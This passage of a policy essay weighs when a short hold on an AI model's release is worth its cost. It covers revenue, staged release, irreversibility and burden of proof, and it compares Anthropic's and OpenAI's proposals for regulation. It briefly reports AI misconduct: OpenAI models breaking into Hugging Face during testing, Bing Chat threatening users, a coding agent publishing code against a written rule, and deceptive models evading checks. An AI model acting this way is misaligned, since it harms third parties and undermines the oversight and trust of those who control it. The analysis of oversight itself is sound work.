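The company also loses revenue. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, reports that Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by the company's own unaudited figures. That is about $3.9 billion every three weeks. Most of it would still come in during a hold, because customers would keep paying for existing models. If a new model would have raised revenue by 5%, delaying it three weeks would cost about $190 million.

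That figure matters more to the company than to the public. When a customer buys from a rival, the company loses the whole sale, but the customer still gets a model. The company may also bear only part of the harm a flawed model does to other people. If it counts a quarter of the harm in the example, its threshold for an 8-unit delay rises from 3.3% to about 13%. The chief executive and a member of the public could therefore agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether to delay it.

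Competition may make a delay even more harmful. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

However, Amodei was describing a delay in pretraining, which pushes back everything the company later builds on that model. The evaluator's hold would postpone one finished product while the researchers carried on with the next. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time even when pretraining is delayed. A delay also shrinks a company's lead only if its rivals keep progressing, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks safety problems slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn.

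Amodei had a reason to make the delay sound expensive, because he was presenting it as a concession. But Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus, where exaggeration is riskier, that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, as Tech Trenches notes in *Same Song, New Ticker*.

Investors seemed to disagree with him. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. Tech Trenches concludes that investors didn't see the six-week delay as a cost.

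This is weak evidence. The shares had already risen about 11% the previous Friday, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). The company was about to join several global share indexes, and funds that track those indexes would have to buy its stock. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions reports of a coming announcement about encryption and speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations. Investors already knew of a delay from the prospectus, so they could have allowed for its cost from the first day of trading.

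### Who has to wait

A hold also keeps the model from people who would use it to protect themselves. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal a model, copy it or use a foreign one, but a volunteer who maintains free software probably can't. A restriction meant to slow attackers could therefore slow defenders more.

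In a mathematical model, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for the unreleased AI model, while defenders need 1.43 years. After a year, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still be without one, so releasing the AI model then would give new abilities to a larger share of defenders than of attackers.

After three weeks, though, the figures would be about 95% and 96%. A hold that short delays both groups almost equally, so this argument counts mainly against long holds. Commey assumed the averages rather than measuring them, and accepts that holding a model back may still be better overall, partly because it stops opportunistic criminals, who have few other ways to get such a tool.

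A developer can also give defenders the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains why this could work better than releasing the model to everyone or withholding it from everyone. An attacker only needs to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it, send it out and wait for users to install it. Giving both the model on the same day makes both faster but still leaves the defender with more to do, and withholding it from both leaves the defender no better off than before.

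With early access to Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the general release. Landolt and colleagues calculate that early access for defenders is the best policy across a range of assumptions. But their estimates of how much AI speeds up each step came from a panel of language models, so the calculation is better evidence that the argument is coherent than of how large the benefit is.

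Defenders need a head start long enough to use. In Commey's model, a head start succeeds only if defenders are protected before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need two months on average, a three-week head start succeeds about 28% of the time and a four-month one about 78%. So when a delay is meant to give people time to repair their software, a shorter one isn't always better, because three weeks may cause most of the inconvenience of a longer delay with little of the protection.

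### What a company can take back

How much harm a test can prevent depends partly on what the developer could do if it found the flaw after release. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can withdraw it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, other people can copy them and run the model themselves, and nobody can recall the copies.

An evaluator needs far less evidence to delay the publication of a model's weights than to delay a hosted service. Suppose a flaw does 20 units of harm for every week that people use the model. If the company hosts the model and withdraws it after three weeks, when it notices the flaw, the total harm is 60 units. If people run published copies for a year, the total is 1,040. Suppose also that testing would catch 60% of flaws and that the delay itself would do 8 units of harm. The delay is then justified for the hosted model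 if the chance of a flaw is above about 22%, and for the published weights if it is above about 1.3%.

A hosted model can be withdrawn, but that does little to reduce harm unless the harm builds up slowly and somebody notices it. An agent could delete a hospital's records on its first day, before anyone could withdraw it.

Economists have studied irreversible decisions since at least 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land or preserve it. For example, a town might be deciding whether to flood a valley to build a reservoir. The reservoir would bring in 10 units this year. From next year on, it is equally likely to be worth 60 units or to cost 40, depending on what the valley turns out to contain.

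If the town builds now, it can expect 20 units on average: 10 this year and 10 later. If it waits a year and learns nothing, it can expect only 10, so it would do better to build now. But suppose biologists can survey the valley in the meantime. The town can then build only if the results are good, which gives it an even chance of 60 units or nothing. That averages 30, so it should wait. Being able to act on the survey raises the expected value of waiting from 10 units to 30. Arrow and Fisher call this 20-unit gain the *quasi-option value*.

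The town shouldn't always wait, however. If the reservoir would bring in 25 units this year instead of 10, building now would be worth 35 on average and would be the right decision, even though nobody could restore the valley. Irreversibility is a reason to wait, but the benefits of building now can outweigh it. Arrow and Fisher made this point themselves, in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote in *Quasi-Option Value*.

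Waiting is also worthless if nobody learns from it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that the option to postpone a decision has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something, and that the information has value only because the decision is still open. If the company holds the model for three weeks without starting the long runs, *s* is zero, so the delay is a pure loss.

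The evaluator also can't add a bonus to the value of her test for keeping the company's options open. Fisher and Hanemann warn that quasi-option value isn't a separate benefit when the analysis already allows for learning. The condition for waiting allows for learning because it counts the harm the company avoids by acting on the test result.

Some losses from waiting are also irreversible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes this point about environmental policy, where a rule may leave expensive equipment idle because it has no other use. If an AI company delays a release by three weeks, a customer who signs a long contract with a rival in the meantime won't return soon.

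### Releasing to a few people first

The town in the reservoir example could learn about the valley without flooding it, but sometimes the only way to learn is to go ahead. An oil company may have to drill before it knows whether a site contains enough oil, and Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some drilling. How much drilling is justified depends on how quickly the information comes. If a few exploratory wells would answer most of the question, the company doesn't need to develop the whole field.

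A *staged release* works like the exploratory wells. The company gives a few customers access first and widens it as evidence comes in. Most customers still have to wait, but the early ones get the benefits and the company sees how people use the model. Customers may give it passwords or combine it with other software in ways no tester had thought of.

A small release, like a small batch of tests, is likely to miss rare failures. If fifty customers each do twenty long runs, the company has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten thousand runs. Early customers may also be unusually careful, and criminals who plan to misuse the model may not be among them or may wait until it is widely available.

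The company also has to look for the right problems. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small share of users before the full launch and found that they liked it, which didn't show whether the update was safe.

Limiting the number of customers usually limits the harm, though not always in proportion. One customer's agent can damage systems belonging to thousands of other people. A staged release also won't protect people for long if the first recipients get the model's weights and one shares them.

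The company can answer the evaluator's question by doing the three-day runs itself, so having fifty customers find out what happens on the third day would expose them to a needless risk. Customers with a four-hour limit could still reveal surprises that the company can't find on its own.

### Precaution on both sides

Someone who wants to delay a release may appeal to the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and calls for regulation even when nobody can show that serious harm is likely. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects this form because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky choices would forbid every choice.

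The product lead could also appeal to precaution. If some customers would have used the model to close security holes, a delay leaves them exposed for three more weeks, so precaution could equally require an immediate release. The evaluator can't answer this by appealing to precaution again, but she can compare the two risks. If the chance of a flaw is 5%, her test averts 12 units of harm on average. If the delay causes 8 units, including the harm from the open security holes, waiting is still better.

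Sunstein's argument refutes the claim that waiting is automatically safe. It doesn't show that waiting and going ahead are equally risky, or that nobody can compare their risks. He also says in *The Paralyzing Principle* that the precautionary principle might do some good by directing attention to neglected problems, which is roughly what the evaluator did.

Someone arguing for delay shouldn't rely too heavily on the fact that a delay ends and a disaster may not, because harm during a delay can also be permanent. The company can release the model later, but it can't undo a break-in that the model might have helped a waiting customer prevent. People can also die during a delay, as research on the drug lag, the wait for new medicines to be approved, illustrates.

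### Several short holds in a row

If a 2-unit delay needs only a 0.8% suspicion of a flaw, an evaluator could ask for thirty of them, one after another, totaling 60 units, without ever having to show the 25% chance of a flaw that a single 60-unit delay requires.

When each round tests for the same flaw, the condition eventually rules out further testing, because each clean result lowers the chance that the flaw exists. Suppose that chance starts at 5% and each round has a 60% chance of catching the flaw if it exists. The chance of a flaw falls to about 2.1% after one clean round, 0.8% after two and 0.3% after three. If the loss from each round is 2 units, the first two rounds are clearly worthwhile, the third roughly breaks even and the fourth is not worthwhile. If the loss is 8 units, only the first is worthwhile. In practice, a second round may be worth even less, since a flaw that escaped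 one set of tasks may well escape a similar set.

Each new question starts with its own estimate, so the case for more testing doesn't weaken in the same way. This is closer to what worries the product lead. If the benefit of each of ten different tests outweighs the harm from delay, the company should in principle do all ten. But a small exaggeration of a test's value matters more when ten people each make one. The harm from delay also doesn't grow evenly. Customers may hardly notice the first three weeks, while a rival may launch in the ninth. The benefit of a fourth hold has to outweigh the harm it adds after the other three, which could be several times the harm it would cause alone.

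Running the tests at the same time avoids much of the delay. Three tests that each take three weeks delay the release by nine weeks if the company runs them one after another, but by only three if it runs them together. That is a good reason to collect everyone's open questions well before the launch date.

Later models may also benefit from what the company learns. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a similar question about pausing AI development to give safety research more time. Knowledge gained early protects more of the models that follow, but it loses value as models become more capable. Knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date, and stronger models may help researchers acquire it faster. The evaluator's results will also lose value as models improve, but the tasks she builds should stay useful for longer, so the next set of long runs could start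 a week sooner.

### Harm that a hold doesn't prevent

All of these calculations assume that postponing the release avoids the harm, which may be only partly true. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes three ways a model could do harm while still inside the company. Someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a later release date would not have prevented the break-in.

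*L* should include only the harm that the hold would prevent. If 30% of the 400 units would happen anyway through internal use, *L* falls to 280, and the suspicion needed to justify an 8-unit delay rises from 3.3% to about 4.8%. If most of the danger comes from theft or internal use, even a strong suspicion may not justify postponing the release, though it may be a very good reason to improve security.

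METR thinks tests before release can prevent many harms and are probably necessary, but that companies should at least check for dangerous abilities earlier, before employees start using a model widely. By that standard, the evaluator's question should have come up before wide internal use began.

Amodei has proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic has its own 14-day version of this wait, but Tech Trenches points out that safety work is exempt and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Still, a wait of this kind addresses a risk from internal use that delaying release does not.

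The evaluator should therefore find out how her colleagues use the model. If some of them already let it run for days, their logs may contain the first evidence about the third day of a run, and she can read them without delaying the release. She should also ask whether those sessions will continue during the hold, because they would expose the company's own passwords to the same risk that the hold is meant to protect customers from.

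## Who should carry the burden, and what could each side be asked to show?

The evaluator and the product lead could agree on the condition for waiting and still disagree about who has to supply the numbers. If nobody can supply them, the decision has to go against one side. Some people think that should be the developer, and others think it should be whoever wants the delay.

### Why the developer might have to show safety

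In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue that a company building high-risk AI should have to make a proactive case that it keeps certain risks below limits set by a regulator. Their illustrative limits are one in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of human control, and one in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. Under their proposal, a company that can't make this case can't go ahead, even if no tester has found anything wrong.

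Wasil and colleagues take the idea from older industries. Designers of American nuclear reactors, for example, must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They also adopt the principle that a poorly understood part of a system is a source of risk. Neither the evaluator nor the product lead knows what the model does on the third day, and under this principle their ignorance counts against the release.

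Under the opposite rule, testers have to find a danger, and the model counts as safe whenever they fail to find one. A company could then make its model look safer by hiring fewer testers or giving them less time.

The developer also knows the most about the model. Buhl and colleagues favor safety cases partly because developers can use that knowledge and choose their own methods. Companies in industries such as energy and transport once showed safety mainly by following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to assess the whole system. A safety case has to show that the system is safe enough, so completing the test plan would not be sufficient. The product lead would still have to explain why four-hour tests show that three-day sessions are safe enough.

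A safety case could draw on three kinds of evidence that Wasil and colleagues describe: what the model does, what happens inside it, and how the developer trained it. For the second kind, they suggest testing the developer's tools. The developer would receive perhaps a hundred models that behave identically, some of them trained to disobey when they infer that nobody is watching, and would have to identify those from their internal workings alone. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues conceded that detailed research on model internals hadn't yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

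### Why the burden might fall on whoever wants to wait

Nobody can prove that an AI model is safe, so a literal demand for proof amounts to a ban. Even to be 95% confident that a model exceeds its permissions in fewer than one in 100,000 long runs, an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs without a violation, according to the statistical rule of three. At three days each, those runs would take nearly 2,500 years in total, although a company could do many at once.

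The limits in *Affirmative safety* concern catastrophes, and a developer could try to meet them by showing that its safeguards would contain a failure. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous abilities. A regulator that strictly enforced these limits might therefore stop the most capable models for years. Some people would welcome that, but they should defend it as a ban rather than present it as a documentation requirement.

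Competition is another reason for putting the burden on whoever wants to wait. If only one company accepts the burden of justifying its releases, it may lose ground to a less careful one, which may then be the first to release the next dangerous model. In OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They mention the "real competitive cost" of the September pause.

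According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, and he doubts that they need much outside pressure. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra gives his argument some support. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against it, because OpenAI failed to prevent the break-in despite strong commercial reasons to do so.

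The product lead's complaint that someone could always ask for three more weeks is also stronger if the developer has to answer every question before release.

### From proof to a stated level of evidence

These objections are weaker if the developer has to meet a stated level of evidence instead of proving safety. For instance, the company could apply NIST's stopping rule and require 149 clean runs at the longest session length it plans to sell. The product lead could meet this standard in a week or two and would know when he had met it.

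This standard would be modest, because an agent that fails in 1% of long runs could easily pass. Over a million runs, that agent would fail about 10,000 times. The company would need monitoring or other safeguards for the failures the tests miss.

A stated standard can also lead people to report effort instead of results. A launch team might write that it spent 500 hours trying to make the model misbehave and found nothing. That result is hard to interpret without knowing which problems the testing could have found. If a model counts as safe once it passes one kind of test, developers may neglect better evidence. Checking whether a model is deceptive may be harder than training an honest one, because a capable deceptive model would try to pass the check. Reviewers should therefore also accept good evidence from training.

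Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks that research alone could easily take decades to produce mature methods. He suggests that companies treat risk rules like their products, releasing an early version and then improving it. Critics should then focus less on a rule's lack of rigour and more on whether the company revises it and resolves the questions it listed as open. Under this approach, the company could adopt the 149-run standard now and tighten it later. It could also loosen the standard, as Anthropic loosened its own commitments when it dropped its pause pledge, so it should publish a reason for each revision.

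Industries have delayed regulation before by demanding strong evidence from the people who were worried. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how tobacco and fossil fuel companies did this by insisting that the science wasn't settled. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". It was always reasonable to ask for more research, but companies kept selling cigarettes while researchers did it.

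Casper and colleagues think the evidence about AI is also skewed, because companies control much of it and researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Someone who had to show that a later chatbot might also threaten users would have lacked the most useful evidence.

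The comparison with tobacco is limited because it concerns laws that Congress delayed for years, and because the people who asked for more evidence in that case turned out to be wrong. Casper and colleagues also distinguish rules about what a company may do with its AI from rules about how the company does it, and argue that uncertainty is a reason to adopt the second kind. Their argument therefore supports requiring the company to run long tests more directly than it supports delaying the release.

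One group of researchers wants strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Even they might accept a three-week delay for testing, because it commits the company to very little.

### What the economics of legal burdens suggests

In 1997, the legal economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier asked which side of a lawsuit should bear the burden of proof to keep down the cost of producing evidence. In their basic model, both sides have access to evidence that reveals the truth, and a party presents it only if doing so helps meet its own burden.

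Suppose there is a chance *p* that the model has a flaw. It would cost the evaluator *E* to show the flaw and the developer *D* to show that there isn't one. If she has the burden, she presents evidence only when the flaw exists, at an average cost of *pE*. If the developer has the burden, it presents evidence only when the flaw doesn't exist, at an average cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Putting the burden on the evaluator is therefore cheaper when

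*pE* < (1 − *p*)*D*

If 5% of models have the flaw (*p* = 5%), the evaluator should have the burden of proof unless her evidence costs more than 19 times as much as the developer's. This is because a rule that made developers show their models lack the flaw would require evidence about 19 sound models for every flawed one.

An in-house evaluator with access to the company's computers can gather evidence at roughly the same cost as the launch team, so the burden would fall on her. An outside evaluator might have to pay a hundred times as much, or be unable to get the evidence at any price, so the same formula puts the burden on the developer.

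But the formula assumes that the evidence already exists. In the scene, nobody will know whether the model has the flaw until someone does the long runs, which cost the same whatever they find. The likelihood of a flaw is then no longer a reason to put the burden on either side, so whoever can test most cheaply should do it. That is the developer, because it owns the model and the computers.

But the developer doesn't know which of a thousand possible tests to run. The evaluator noticed the gap between four hours and three days with almost no effort. It makes sense for the evaluator to identify the gap and for the company to pay for the testing that would fill it. An outsider could also identify gaps if the company published its test plan and session limits. She might need only an hour of reading, even without access to the model.

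In 2012, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that there is no special reason to make "more likely than not" the standard of proof. He thought a court should consider how each possible standard would affect people's behavior, including how much harmful conduct it would deter and how much useful conduct it would discourage.

Kaplow wrote mainly about lawsuits, but his approach also works for a release. If only a proven failure can delay a launch, the launch team has little to lose by planning short tests. If an open question can delay it, the team has a reason to test three-day sessions before anyone asks. But if the standard for delay is very low, the company might drop useful features to avoid arguments, or stop hiring people who ask awkward questions.

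The right standard probably also depends on who is asking for the delay. An in-house evaluator annoys her colleagues whenever she delays a launch, and they may influence her next promotion, so she will tend to object too rarely. An outsider who loses nothing from a delay may object too often, especially if he works for a rival. The company could therefore accept a weaker case from its own evaluator than from an outsider. But it shouldn't deny an outsider access to the long-run logs and then reject his concern because he hasn't seen them.

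Both articles also take account of the consequences of mistakes. The developer doesn't bear all the harm that a flawed model does to other people, so someone outside the launch team should check the developer's estimate of that harm, whichever side has the burden.

| | What they can show fairly cheaply | What nobody should ask of them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves in the uses it sells, and how well the safeguards work | That no failure is possible |
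| In-house evaluator | Which use the tests missed, how to test it, and which result should change the decision | That the model will fail |
| Outside evaluator with limited access | What the published tests left out, and what the company wouldn't let her examine | Results that depend on runs or records the company has withheld |

### Power to block a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for binding rules on frontier AI, modelled on those for aviation. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported laws requiring companies to disclose what they were doing. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were too unclear for legislators to target them well.

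Amodei describes the government's new power in two ways. He first writes that the authorities should block or reverse a release if the model doesn't meet high standards of safety. Later, in his list of specific proposals, he writes that the government may block a model if it finds, in light of an outside assessment, that the model presents unacceptable risks. If the assessment is inconclusive, the authorities would block the model under the first wording because it hasn't met the standard, but the company could release it under the second because the government hasn't found an unacceptable risk.

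The aviation comparison suits the first wording better, since a manufacturer has to show that a new design meets the safety rules before an airline can fly it. The comparison may also understate the harm of delay, because passengers can usually fly in an older aircraft if a new one is a year late. But delaying a medicine can lead to deaths, and so can delaying a model that would have helped a hospital fix its security.

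The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay follows the second wording. It covers developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to engage an independent evaluator regularly and test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

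Under one of several options Anthropic offers for stopping unsafe models, a government agency could act on any of four violations: the developer failed to publish the required reports, the developer used an unqualified or biased evaluator, the evaluator didn't have enough time or access, or the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

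The violation for giving evaluators too little time would help an evaluator most, because the agency would only have to show that she couldn't do her job properly, not that the model was dangerous. That would give outside evaluators some bargaining power, since a developer that allowed two days for a three-week job would risk a ban on its next release.

The evaluator in the scene couldn't use it, because she works for the company. Even an independent evaluator might find it too slow, because her main task would be to review a risk report that the developer publishes every six months. Anthropic also sets no minimum number of days for her work. She would have to connect the model's permissions to a catastrophe, which is possible for an agent with a hospital's passwords but far-fetched for one that books travel.

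Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, perhaps with temporary orders in emergencies, and might not be allowed to act on its own judgement of the risk. Those limits would protect developers from an arbitrary official, but they would also leave the agency little it could do if an evaluator had plenty of time, found nothing definite and was still worried.

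### A waiting period for building the next model

Amodei went further in November. According to Diario TI, he proposed letting regulators block training runs and internal uses, as well as releases, if the risk was unacceptable. An agency would also set capability thresholds, and a developer couldn't train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without matching improvements in safety. He didn't propose values for the thresholds.

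He also wants the law to require the wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build the next ones. Nobody would have to show that the model was dangerous, and the wait would end automatically unless a qualified agency extended it. Of all the proposals, this one has the clearest default and time limit.

But the wait doesn't apply to releases, so the company in the scene could sell its agent on the first day. The evaluator might still benefit, since the developer would have two or three months to study the model before it helped with further research. She would need some other rule to keep the model from customers in the meantime.

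Anthropic's own delay lasts 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it, and that Amodei thinks even a short delay keeps a new model from being used immediately to work on the next one. The evaluator's long runs wouldn't fit into 14 days unless someone had already prepared the tasks.

Tech Trenches doubts that a voluntary rule means much. The blog's author gives his coding agents written rules, but one agent twice published code to a shared repository even though a rule in capital letters prohibited it. He concludes that a written rule is only a request unless software enforces it. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic's staff, who could report a breach that outsiders wouldn't notice.

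### Shared thresholds and a standards body

Hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before advancing past each successive capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree in advance on the monitoring improvements each step would require.

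The developer would carry the burden and, by default, would stop at a threshold. OpenAI doesn't specify who would judge the demonstration, how long a review could last or what role governments would have. It accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. If the company judges its own demonstration, the proposal differs little from the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to TechCrunch, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because they depend on the company's internal code, so a developer could cross a threshold without anyone else being able to confirm it.

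Altman had explained the change of emphasis in September, arguing that older safety frameworks concentrated on finished models and that companies now need to look harder at development, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. This makes sense after the Hugging Face break-in, but the newest proposals offer less to someone who wants a release delayed than Anthropic's June framework did.

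An industry standards body might offer more. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in July that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. Two months later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up their own body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

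Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning an AI safety organisation modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* lists its planned tasks, which include supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The planners hadn't decided whether the organisation would do any testing itself. They didn't expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights can't be recalled once published.

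Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies hadn't set out the authority's enforcement powers. A minimum testing time for long-running agents would be an obvious early standard, and rivals could adopt it together without giving any of them an advantage. Without enforcement, the product lead could still ignore it.

| Proposal | If nobody shows anything | Who must show what | Time limit |
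|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Release | An agency must show one of four violations, perhaps to a court | None; the evaluator must have "sufficient" time |
| Amodei's waiting period | Wait before using a much stronger model to build others | The reports don't specify what the agency must show to extend it | 60 to 90 days, unless extended |
| Anthropic's trial | Wait before using a new frontier model to build others | Nobody | 14 days |
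| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Stop at the threshold | The developer must show sufficient safeguards, to an unnamed judge | None |
| Industry standards body | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### Too much power, or too little

Some critics fear that these plans would give the largest companies control over their competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Fladgate reports that Amodei asked in September for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could agree on safety standards, and that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that this could be seen as "moat digging".

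Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video company, objects more to the regulator. Quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but never explains how to make the officials who could shut it down trustworthy. Anthropic's June framework partly answers him by including court hearings and a list of violations. It is harder to answer his other objection, that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules, so exempting small firms doesn't solve the problem.

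Other critics want much more. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for binding international rules in place of voluntary industry standards. thezvi supports mandatory tests and audits but doubts that Amodei's version would constrain companies, because an uncooperative one could meet the requirements with a risk report that reveals little. He points out that Anthropic already writes one framework for California's law and another for its own use.

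Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts Anthropic's sincerity. According to Diario TI, he argues that the company is lobbying for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive writes in essays. A draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state laws, but the November essay says that states should be free to go further.

Most of these critics distrust whoever would judge the evidence, though they disagree about nearly everything else. Moving the burden to the developer won't satisfy Sanders if the developer also decides whether it has met that burden, and letting an official decide won't satisfy Le Pogam. A rule that requires very little judgement at the first step might avoid some of this distrust.

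### A burden that moves from one side to the other

The following rule is the author's own synthesis of the American approach to testing chemicals, the courts' rule on requests for more time and the FDA's clinical hold. No company or law uses it in this form. Under this rule, a specific reason is enough for a short hold. The developer must then answer that reason, and each extension requires stronger evidence than the one before.

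| Stage | Who must show what | What happens if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hold | The evaluator names a gap in the tests, a way to fill it and a result that should change the decision | The release goes ahead |
| The hold, up to 21 days | The developer provides test results, a limit on use that avoids the gap, or a good reason why the gap doesn't matter | The hold continues |
| First extension, up to 14 days | The evaluator shows something new, such as a near miss or a sign that the test didn't work | The release goes ahead |
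| Later extensions | The evaluator shows a measured problem, such as more failures than the previous model had | The release goes ahead |

A reviewer from outside both teams would decide whether each side had done its part. At the first stage, he would check only that the reason was specific and that the planned tests had left the gap, without estimating how dangerous the model was. The 21 days would count only while the evaluator had the model and the computers she needed, so the launch team couldn't use up her time by delivering them late. If she had both and did nothing, the hold would expire.

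The standard rises because each further period of delay causes a larger loss. Suppose the first three weeks cause a loss of 2 units, the next three 8 and the three after that 20. With the 60% test and 400 units of harm from the earlier example, the chance of a flaw would have to exceed 0.8% to justify the first period, 3.3% for the second and 8.3% for the third. If her estimate starts at 5% and the first round finds no flaw, it falls to about 2.1%, too low to justify a second round. A near miss might raise it to 10%, which would be high enough.

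In the opening scene, the evaluator hands in her one-page request on the Thursday before a Tuesday launch. The reviewer checks the test plan and confirms the gap she identified, so she gets the hold, although she still has no evidence that the model misbehaves.

The product lead now has to answer her, but he has no data on longer sessions to show that the gap doesn't matter. He could wait for the results of the long runs, but his best choice is probably to release the model on Tuesday with a four-hour session limit. This would avoid the gap and end the hold for most customers, leaving only those who need longer sessions to wait.

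If all 200 runs are clean, the company lifts the limit, and the evaluator needs new grounds to object again. If the model uses a forbidden password on the second day of one run, the limit stays until the company has repaired the model and tested the repair. The case is harder if the model tries the password but a safeguard stops it. The evaluator could use that near miss to get 14 more days to test the model on tasks that give it similar opportunities to misuse a password.

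### Where the rule could go wrong

A specific reason for delay is easy to write, especially with an AI model's help. If ten people each submit a good one, the company could face ten holds. Collecting questions early and running the tests together would help. The company could also accept late questions only if something new has come up, but that rule would have excluded the evaluator's question. The company might therefore make an exception when customers would bear the risk.

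The rule also wouldn't have helped the GPT-4o testers, who couldn't name a gap. And it depends on somebody asking, so if no one thinks of a particular use, the model is released on the planned date without anyone having checked that use.

The rising standard works well for faults that testing readily finds, but its most serious weakness is rare failures. The 200 runs will probably miss them, leaving the evaluator with nothing to justify an extension. For a model that could help cause a catastrophe, the developer should therefore keep the burden throughout, as OpenAI's framework already requires at the High threshold. Three weeks may also be too short for such a model, since one tester reported that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities took two months to appear.

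A company that adopted the rule alone would still be competing with rivals that hadn't. The limited release in the scene reduces that disadvantage, but it wouldn't help a developer that planned to publish the model's weights, since users could remove the limit.

The reviewer would need protection too. If he reports to the chief executive, the chief executive can overrule him, much as OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. The company could let him impose the first 21 days of a hold on his own authority and require the board's written approval to end the hold early. The chief executive could still persuade the board, but the board would have to record its reasons before the launch.
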